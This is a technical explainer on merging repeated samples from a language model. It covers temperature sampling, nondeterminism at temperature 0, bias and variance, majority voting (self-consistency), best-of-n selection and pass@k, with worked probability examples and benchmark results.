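# Combining repeated samples from one language model by voting, averaging and merging intervals

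## Why a language model gives different answers to the same question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, usually choosing each piece by a random draw, so the same question can get different replies. Engineers and researchers use this variation by sending one question to a model many times and merging the replies into a single answer. They use a majority vote for names or choices, a mean or median for numbers, and several other rules for intervals such as "between 40 and 60". Merging requires more computation but no retraining. It sometimes raises accuracy a great deal, but it can also have no effect or make the result worse, depending on how the variation arises and what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

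A sample is one complete answer drawn at random from the model. The prompt is the text that the model receives, including the question.

### From scores to a random draw

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, set out what happens at a single step. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. From the text so far it computes one number for each of them, the token's logit. A higher logit marks a more likely continuation, but logits are not probabilities: they can be negative, and they need not add up to one. A formula known as the softmax converts them:

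pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the user or operator of the model sets. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and, for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model gives Canberra a logit of 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
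|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The logits are the same in every row, but the temperature T changes the ratio between any two probabilities, which equals exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T). Canberra is 7.4 times as likely as Sydney at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution but doesn't change the order of the tokens.

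To pick a token, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a pseudo-random number in that range and picks the token whose stretch contains it. At T = 1, Canberra's stretch runs from 0 to 0.665 and Sydney's from 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 yields Sydney. The software appends the token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and this repeats until the reply is complete. A deterministic procedure generates the pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed therefore gives the same draws, and the same reply as long as everything else in the computation is also the same.

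Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls, and at T = 0.1 Canberra already has a probability of 99.995%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this setting usually switches to greedy decoding.

### From tokens to final answers

One unlikely token early in a reply can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just 20 tokens for a model with 50,000 tokens to choose from. Most of this variety doesn't matter to somebody who wants to know the capital of Australia, because many wordings lead to the same final answer. This is especially true for models that write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the answer.

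Merging therefore depends on the answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities that a model gives each possible final answer under a fixed prompt and fixed settings. In principle, one can compute an answer's probability by multiplying the token probabilities within each text that ends in that answer, then adding up the products.

Greedy decoding does not always return the most probable answer. Suppose a model can begin its solution to an arithmetic problem in three ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to the answer 12. The other two have a probability of 30% each, and both always lead to 15. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and returns 12 every time, although 15 has a probability of 60%. A majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer among many samples, would return 15.

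Nobody can add up the probabilities of 10⁹³ texts, so people estimate the answer distribution by sampling from it. Sun and Zhang (2026) state formally in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that, with the prompt and settings fixed, the share of runs that end in a given answer converges to that answer's probability as the number of runs grows. Convergence is slow, because the standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the answer's true probability and n is the number of samples. For an answer with a true probability of 60%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points after 25 samples and still about 5 after 100.

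Sun and Zhang also prove that there is a quicker method than counting answers when the model's token probabilities are available. In each run, they find the token that settles the answer, record the probabilities of all the alternatives at that point, and average these over the runs. At temperature 1, with no tokens excluded from the draw, this average converges to the same distribution as counting, with less noise. In an experiment with simulated shoppers, it cut the computation needed by a factor of up to 20. The gain should shrink when a long chain of thought has already fixed the answer before the deciding token, because the probabilities are then close to 0 or 1 and add little information beyond the answer itself.

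### Why answers can vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it should give the same answer to a question every time, but on shared servers it often doesn't. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) asked six models questions about compass directions, repeating each question up to 30 times. Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed reduced the variation for most models, but no combination of settings removed it for all of them. Only the model they ran on their own machine always gave the same answers under a fixed seed. They suspected that the others varied because cloud services use parallel hardware, on which calculations can finish in an unpredictable order.

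That common suspicion was partly right. The current explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and Thinking Machines published in September 2025. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. For speed, the low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different sizes of batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The order does not vary at random. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got results identical to the last bit. But the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user cannot see or control, so the output looks random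 from the outside.

The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. One benchmark run took 42 seconds with these routines instead of 26, even after some tuning.

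Rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's top token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, and in each of those the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. Coarser number formats produced more changes. In a separate run, 320 tokens changed in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 45 in the finer float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. The bfloat16 rate is about 1% (320 in 32,640), and if changes were independent, a 100-token reply would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

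The text of a response can change without changing its final answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, replaced one component of the serving software with another that does the same mathematics in a different order. The text changed on 55% of 256 school mathematics problems, while accuracy differed by 2.3 percentage points. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), three identical reruns at temperature 0 each changed one or two of 41 answers.

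This residual variation is too small and too dependent on the server's traffic to help much with merging, so people who want more varied answers raise the temperature or change the prompt. Some hosted models do not let users set the temperature. The software that *AgentFairBench* (2026) used to reach its main model exposed neither temperature nor seed, and about two thirds of repeated identical calls returned a different score. A model run on the researchers' own hardware at temperature 0 returned the same score on 97.3% of repeated calls. The hosted model varied far more than rounding would be expected to cause, and *AgentFairBench* concludes that it was not decoding greedily.

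### Random error and shared error

Suppose a model, asked for the height of a tower in metres, gives one of five answers with equal probability: 112, 116, 118, 124 or 130. Their average is 120. If the tower is really 100 metres high, each sample's error has two parts. The random error is the difference between the sample and 120, which varies in size and sign and averages to zero over the long run. The shared error is the difference between 120 and 100, which is the same for every sample.

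With squared errors the two parts add up exactly. For the mean of n independent samples,

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

where b is the shared error and σ² is the variance of a single sample, which is 40 for these five answers. Averaging divides the second term by n and leaves the first alone. The table applies this to the 100-metre tower and to another tower of 118 metres for which the model happens to give the same five answers.

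| Samples averaged | Squared error, true height 100 | Squared error, true height 118 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 44 |
| 5 | 408 | 12 |
| 25 | 401.6 | 5.6 |
| No limit | 400 | 4 |

Averaging removes up to 91% of the squared error for the second tower but at most 9% for the first, where the estimate stays 20 metres too high however many samples are averaged. The samples are the same in both cases, so their spread can't be used to tell which case applies. Close agreement among samples shows only that the random error is small.

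*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses this split to describe whole models. Statisticians traditionally estimate the two parts by training a model repeatedly, but here the variation comes from a single trained model. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the variance share of the total error. If that share is v, the squared error of the mean of n samples is (1 − v) + v/n times that of a single sample. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit using the correlation ρ between the errors of different samples. Under this approach, n correlated estimates are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, thirty samples are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than two.

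Names and multiple-choice answers can't be averaged, but their errors still have a random part and a shared part. Shared error occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and drawing more samples then makes that answer more likely to win the vote. How much of the error is shared also depends on what stays fixed between samples. A misleading phrase in the prompt pushes every sample the same way if the prompt never changes. Varying the wording makes some of that error random, so merging the samples can reduce it.

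### Crowds of people and second guesses

Both halves of this were known from studies of people long before language models. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, examined 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth and reported a median of 1,207 pounds, against a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found copying errors. The median was 1,208 pounds, and the true weight and the mean guess were both 1,197. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked the same people to guess twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses tends to beat either one, though it helps less than averaging guesses from two different people. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment under a plan registered in advance, and a McGraw Hill statistics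 exercise quotes their conclusion that the average of one person's two guesses is more accurate than either guess alone.

Repeated samples from one model are much more like one person's repeated guesses than like the guesses of the crowd at Plymouth. A butcher and a farmer have seen different cattle and go wrong for different reasons, so much of the error that one person would repeat in every guess varies randomly across the crowd and cancels out. All samples from a model come from the same parameters and training data, so a false belief in that data affects every sample. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model as "not a true crowd" and likens repeated sampling to Vul and Pashler's experiment. Raising the temperature can make the samples look as varied as a crowd's guesses, but *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes spread among estimates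 from weakly correlated errors, and a crowd's accuracy comes from the weak correlation. Sampling a model repeatedly does have one advantage over asking a person twice. A person may remember the first guess and stay close to it, whereas each fresh call to a model starts from the prompt alone.

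## Majority voting over sampled answers

When the answer is a name, an option letter or an exact number, the usual way to merge repeated samples is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for chains of thought in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and named it self-consistency. Although the method is more commonly called majority voting, the most frequent answer wins even if it gets less than half of the votes.

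### From the prompt to the winning answer

The user first writes a prompt that asks for a chain of thought followed by a final answer in a fixed form. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues put eight solved problems in front of each question, with solutions ending in "The answer is" and a number, and most replies followed that pattern. The user then draws k samples at a temperature above 0, each in a separate call. A short program finds the final answer in each reply, rewrites it in a standard form and counts:

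â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the standardised final answer of sample i, and the sum runs over all k samples. The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a, and â is the answer with the most votes. The formula doesn't include the reasoning, so two samples that reach 25 by different routes give it two votes, even if one of them reached 25 only because two mistakes cancelled out.

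Most of the practical difficulty lies in finding and standardising the answers. Suppose ten samples answer a question about a probability as follows.

| Final answer as written | Samples |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

A program that compares the answers character by character returns 2/3, with four votes. The last three rows all contain the same number, so a program that first converts every answer to a fraction returns 1/2, with six votes. Standardising can also go too far. Rounding to two decimals makes 1/3 and 0.33 equal, which is useful if the question allows an approximation but hides an error if it doesn't. The program that Wang and colleagues used for arithmetic took the first number after "The answer is". That works for "The answer is 25" but would turn "The answer is 3 hours and 20 minutes" into 3.

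Some replies contain no usable answer, often because a long chain of thought ran into the length limit. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, treated such replies as abstentions. They also standardised the answers without consulting the correct one. A program with access to the correct answer might merge variants of it more thoroughly than variants of wrong answers, which would inflate the score. Extraction errors also occur on multiple-choice questions. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found 20 distinct extracted answers from one model on a benchmark with four options. Removing the replies that matched none of the options left exactly four distinct answers.

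The last step is to break any tie, for example by picking one of the tied answers at random, taking the one that appeared first or drawing another sample. Ties matter most when k is small. With a random tie-break, two samples are no better than one, because the vote returns their shared answer if they agree and one of the two at random if they differ. When a question has only two possible answers, four samples are likewise no better than three, six no better than five, and so on.

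### Why a vote can beat greedy decoding

The arithmetic example in the previous section showed that greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer. How reliably a vote finds that answer depends on the number of samples. Suppose a model can follow one of four reasoning paths, which separate at the first token. One path has probability 0.4 and leads to answer A. The other three have probability 0.2 each and lead to answer B. Greedy decoding always returns A, while a random sample returns B with probability 0.6. A vote returns B 68% of the time with 5 samples, 83% with 21 and 98% with 101.

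This is an advantage only if B is correct. Wang and colleagues expected the correct answer to be in B's position more often, because a problem usually has several valid solutions that all end in the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted only the first 20 miles and returned 40. One sample calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

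### The experiments of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested voting on four language models, which were, from smallest to largest, UL2, LaMDA, GPT-3 (in two versions) and PaLM. The models had between 20 billion and 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The tasks covered arithmetic, common-sense questions and puzzles such as joining the last letters of several words. The researchers drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. They compared voting with a single chain of thought produced by greedy decoding.

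On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The best earlier result, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model with additional training and a second model of the same size that checked its solutions, neither of which voting needed. PaLM also gained 12.5 percentage points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 6.3 on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps. Gains were smaller where accuracy was already high, such as 1.1 points on easy science questions that PaLM answered with 95.3% accuracy before voting. The weakest model, UL2, gained only 3.2 points on GSM8K, and on the last-letter puzzle it scored zero with or without voting. Most of the improvement came from the first few samples, and the researchers recommended starting with 5 or 10.

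Weighting each vote by the text's probability, adjusted for length, gave PaLM an accuracy of 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as the plain count. The adjusted probabilities of different samples were so similar that the weights hardly mattered. Without the adjustment, accuracy dropped to 59.9%, not much better than greedy decoding. It may have dropped because sampling already gives each path votes in proportion to its probability, so the weights count that probability a second time. In the four-path example, A's expected score becomes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and B's becomes 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, so A wins again.

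Beam search looks for the most probable text by keeping several partial texts at each step and extending the most probable ones. This did not help either. Keeping ten partial texts instead of one lowered UL2's accuracy on AQuA from 23.6% to 16.1%, while a vote over ten samples reached 25.3%.

A single random sample from UL2 scored 19.7% on AQuA, about four points less than greedy decoding. Newer work usually measures the gain from voting against the average accuracy of random samples, so part of that gain may only recover the accuracy lost by sampling randomly instead of decoding greedily.

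### What voting adds for reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write much longer chains of thought, in which the model checks its steps and tries other approaches before it answers. If these reasoning models already correct many of their own mistakes, voting might improve their scores only slightly. Several papers report scores both with and without voting. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) used 64 samples, *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 512, and Althoubi used 8.

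The table shows some of their results, with PaLM's for comparison. AIME is an American school mathematics exam with 30 questions a year, all with whole-number answers, and HMMT is a harder student tournament. MATH-500 has 500 older competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last column gives the gain as a share of single-sample errors.

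| Source | Model | Benchmark | k | One sample | Vote | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 40 | 56.5% (greedy) | 74.4% | 41% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | AIME 2024 | 64 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 5% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 64 | 55.5% | 83.3% | 62% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME 2024 | 64 | 70.0% | 86.7% | 56% |
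| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 512 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 30% |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 512 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 63% |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 512 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 66% |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 512 | 68.9% | 72.2% | 11% |
| Althoubi | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | MATH-500 | 8 | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% |
| Althoubi | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | MATH-500 | 8 | 85.4% | 89.8% | 30% |

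Majority voting now adds less on easy benchmarks, because models make few errors there. In Althoubi's experiment, voting raised the MATH-500 scores of four reasoning models by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. But it removed about 25% of the errors in each group. On harder tests the reasoning models gained more than the others, with 9.2 points against 4.7 on AIME and 5.3 against 3.5 on GPQA Diamond.

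Fu and colleagues' results also show that voting still helps reasoning models. Across three models and up to five benchmarks, voting raised accuracy in all 14 combinations, by between 3.3 and 15.3 points. Those gains are about as large as PaLM's in 2022, although they took 512 samples instead of 40. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. AIME 2025, for example, has 30 questions, so GPT-OSS-120B's gain of 5.2 points is about one and a half questions. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 random draws from a pool of 4,096 samples per question, which removes most of the sampling noise but not the effect of which 30 questions happened to be on the exam. Averages also hide differences between questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA Diamond questions for two small models.

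GPT-4o, which did not use a long chain of thought, has the weakest result in the table. Voting over 64 samples raised its score by only 4.1 points on an exam where it rarely found the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this small gain to the independence of the samples, since no sample can build on or correct another. A model can build on and correct its own reasoning within a single sample, which can be a better use of the same computation. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off reached 89.8% with an eight-sample vote, using about 7,000 tokens per problem. With reasoning on, it reached 95.8% with one sample of about 4,400 tokens.

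Voting over long reasoning samples takes a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra samples per question and 100 million extra tokens. Far fewer samples may give much of the benefit. Ma and Zhang tested three reasoning models on 150 questions from contests held in 2025 and 2026. When they increased the number of samples per vote from 8 to 16, the models' scores went from 71.3% to 69.6%, from 78.0% to 81.3%, and from 84.0% to 84.2%. Under a fixed time limit, more samples can lower the score. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a mathematics contest in which the whole system had five hours on one GPU. The score of gpt-oss-20b fell from 31 with 8 attempts per problem to 26 with 32, because each attempt had less time.

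### Free text and program code

Counting identical answers fails when correct answers rarely match word for word. If ten samples each explain in a sentence why a bridge closed, they will probably all be worded differently and get one vote each. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that voting could extend to such answers if there were a way to measure whether two of them agree or contradict each other.

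One solution is to group the answers by meaning. A language model compares them in pairs and judges whether each implies the other. "The bridge closed because of rust" and "Corrosion forced the closure of the bridge" go into one group, "An earthquake closed the bridge" goes into another, and the user receives an answer from the largest group. "Corrosion in the northern cables forced the closure" implies the first sentence, but not the reverse, and whether the two should count as the same answer depends on what the user needs to know. The model's judgements can also be inconsistent. It may match the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for 10 samples to 780 for 40.

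Putting all the samples into one prompt and having a model pick the most consistent answer takes only one extra call. But the model isn't strictly counting votes, so its choice may depend on the order, length or style of the samples, and the prompt gets longer with every sample. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, used this method with Google's Gemini 2.5 models and concluded that sampling many answers had become wasteful. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. That is one of the 250 test questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at around 10 samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo attributes the fall to occasional wrong samples, but the selecting model also had more text to compare, and the experiment had no plain vote count that could separate the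 two causes. The larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples. Loo considers that too small a gain for 15 times the tokens, and it would be for most uses, but it removes four fifths of the errors.

When the samples are programs, a user can group them by their outputs instead of their text, since two programs that sort a list may share hardly any text. The user runs every program on the same inputs, groups those that return the same results, and takes a program from the largest group. This requires a set of inputs but no knowledge of the correct results. It can't separate programs that differ only on inputs outside that set, and if most programs reflect the same misunderstanding of the task, the chosen program will too.

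Ma and Zhang used program outputs to revise majority votes on mathematics questions. After a vote over 16 ordinary samples, the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and the researchers ran them. They replaced the winning answer only if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and spoiled no right ones. Under the same rule, eight more ordinary samples in place of the programs raised accuracy by only 0.15 points, because they usually confirmed the vote or failed to agree. Running the code seems to matter, although a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers took one set of programs and either ran them or had the model predict their output. The predictions never changed a vote. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but the changes involved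 only five distinct questions.

### Best-of-n and pass@k

Voting differs from best-of-n selection, in which a scorer rates each of n samples and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The scorer may be a model trained to recognise good solutions, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, or a formula. An answer that appears only once can win, which happens in a vote only if every answer appears once. Both methods need the same computation to generate the samples, and *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) computes both from the same outputs. Best-of-n also requires running the scorer, and its result depends on how good the scorer is.

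Selecting an answer with a poor scorer can lose most of the benefit of repeated sampling. When Wang and colleagues kept the sample to which GPT-3 itself assigned the highest probability, accuracy rose far less than with a vote over the same number of samples. Better scorers have had mixed results. When an 8-billion-parameter model's samples disagreed, Ma and Zhang had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, choose among the five most frequent answers. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions and fell by 1.1 on another. A related method uses the scorer during generation to decide which partial solutions to continue. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared this method with voting on four mathematics exams, using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 64 samples. A single sample averaged 49.8%, the vote 59.6% and the guided search 61.0%. On AIME 2025,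 however, the vote scored higher than the guided search, 67.0% to 59.6%.

Pass@k is a way of measuring samples and doesn't select an answer at all. It counts a question as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. With 64 samples, pass@64 is 96%, but the vote will almost certainly return the wrong answer. A user can benefit from the high pass@k only with a way to recognise the correct sample, such as tests for a program or a proof checker.

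Pass@k is also the upper limit for any method that picks one of the k samples, including voting and best-of-n. In Ma and Zhang's main experiment, the 16-sample vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in 87.7%. A perfect scorer could therefore have beaten the vote by at most 9.3 points. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the full DeepSeek-R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with a single sample, 86.7% with a majority vote and 90.0% on pass@64. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the last two scores differ by one question.

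Published scores often look alike even when they measure different things. "Avg@16" means the average accuracy of 16 samples, which estimates single-call accuracy, while "cons@16" or "maj@16" means the accuracy of a vote over them. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) warns against conflating avg@16 with pass@16, the share of questions for which at least one of 16 samples is correct. The two scores were 82.29% and 93.33% for the same 397-billion-parameter model. Pass@k means very little on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options has a single-call accuracy of 25% but a pass@16 of 99%.

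## When voting raises accuracy and when it lowers it

As the number of samples on a question grows, a majority vote becomes almost certain to return the model's most likely answer, so more samples raise accuracy when that answer is right and lower it when it is wrong. The most likely answer is wrong quite often. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) sampled gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeatedly on MATH-500. For both models, wrong answers outvoted the correct one on more than a quarter of the problems.

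### Questions with two possible answers

Take a question with only two possible answers, such as yes and no, and suppose that each sample is correct with probability p. A vote over an odd number K of samples is correct when more than half of them are, which happens with probability

Σⱼ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, for j from (K + 1)/2 to K

C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of K. For three votes, the sum has two terms, 3p²(1 − p) for exactly two correct samples and p³ for three. At p = 0.6, these are 0.432 and 0.216, for a total of 64.8%.

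| Votes | Accuracy at p = 0.6 | Accuracy at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |

The columns are symmetric, so voting lowers accuracy at p = 0.4 by as much as it raises it at p = 0.6. At p = 0.5, accuracy stays at 50% however many samples the vote includes.

This is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. If independent jurors are each right with the same probability above one half, a majority of them is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If that probability is below one half, the majority's accuracy approaches zero. Critics usually attack the assumption of independence, since real jurors hear the same lawyers and talk to each other. Separate calls to a model meet that assumption rather well, because each one is a fresh draw from the same answer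 distribution. The other assumption, that p is above one half, often fails. In this formula, the error that a model's samples share appears as a low value of p.

The tables here list only odd numbers of votes because, when ties are broken at random, adding a fourth vote to three doesn't change accuracy. Liu (2026) gives a short proof in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that compares four votes with the three left after deleting one at random. A clear majority among the four remains a majority after the deletion, and a tie becomes a correct majority half of the time, the same as with a random tie-break.

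### Questions with many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote with less than half of the probability, as long as it is more likely than each wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but spreads its mistakes over many answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses an example in which the model is right 20% of the time and its wrong answers all differ. The table compares two questions on which a single sample is right 30% of the time.

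| Votes | One wrong answer at 70% | Seven wrong answers at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 43.4% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

When a question has three or more options, single-call accuracy alone doesn't determine accuracy after voting. Liu proves that for any probability of the correct answer strictly between 0 and 1, there are two answer distributions that share that probability but differ in accuracy after three votes.

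*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from AVERITEC, a set of fact-checking claims with four possible verdicts. On one claim, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so a vote over many samples gets it right. On another, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples gets it wrong. Accuracy can't rise steadily with the number of samples on a question of the second kind, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a steady rise as a property of majority voting.

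Even so, a small vote can help on a question that a large vote gets wrong. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 35%, and the other 35% is spread over answers so varied that they almost never repeat. Accuracy rises from 30.0% with one sample to 32.6% with three and 39.8% with five, because any answer that appears twice beats the scattered ones. In much larger votes, only the two leading answers matter, and the wrong one is slightly more likely, so accuracy is below 3% with a thousand samples.

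### How many votes are enough

How quickly a vote settles depends on the margin, which is the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up. To see why, compare the leading answer with one rival. Score each sample +1 if it gives the leader, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least the margin, and the rival can tie with the leader or overtake it only if the K scores add up to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded numbers, limits the probability of that to exp(−K · margin²/2). With m possible answers there are m − 1 rivals, so

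P(the vote returns the most likely answer) ≥ 1 − (m − 1) exp(−K · margin²/2)

For a question with four options, the following numbers of votes guarantee that the most likely answer wins at least 95% of the time.

| Margin | Sufficient number of votes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 205 |
| 0.1 | 819 |
| 0.05 | 3,276 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this growth is unavoidable in general, since in some cases a vote with 1/margin² samples or fewer keeps a fixed chance of failing. The same paper finds that the number of samples needed for best-of-n grows only as 1/margin. Best-of-n needs fewer because the correct answer has to appear only once if the scorer can recognise it, while in a vote it has to appear more often than any other answer.

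The vote counts in the table are higher than necessary. For two answers at 60% and 40%, the bound gives 150 votes, but by the binomial formula fewer than 70 are enough. A tighter bound uses the square roots of the probabilities. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that with K votes, a correct answer with probability p₁ beats a more likely wrong answer with probability p₂ with a probability of less than exp(−K(√p₂ − √p₁)²). With the roles exchanged, the same formula limits how often a wrong answer beats a more likely correct one. For the question with a correct answer at 30% and seven wrong ones at 10%, it lowers the sufficient number of votes from 248 to 93.

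### From one question to a set of questions

The vote-accuracy curve plots a benchmark score, which is an average over questions, against the number of votes. We can find its shape by starting with a single question that has two possible answers, where each sample is correct with probability q, and adding two votes to an existing 2n + 1.

The two new votes can change the result only if the old ones were split as evenly as possible. If n were correct and n + 1 wrong, two correct new votes turn a wrong result into a right one. This has probability C(2n+1, n) qⁿ(1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹ · q². If n + 1 were correct and n wrong, two wrong new votes spoil a right result, with probability C(2n+1, n+1) qⁿ⁺¹(1 − q)ⁿ · (1 − q)². The two binomial coefficients are equal, so subtracting leaves

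change in accuracy = C(2n+1, n+1) [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ (2q − 1)

Because the factor 2q − 1 has the same sign at every step, accuracy on a two-answer question keeps rising with more votes if q is above one half and keeps falling if q is below. The factor [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ determines how long the changes last. It shrinks quickly when q is close to 0 or 1 and slowly when q is near one half. Accuracy therefore levels off after a few votes on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but keeps changing for longer on questions it gets right about 50% of the time.

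Accuracy on a set that contains both easy and hard questions can therefore switch between rising and falling as more samples are added to the vote. Suppose that 60% of the questions are easy, with q = 0.8, and 40% are hard, with q = 0.3.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.00% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.40% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.05% |
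| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.04% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 62.43% |
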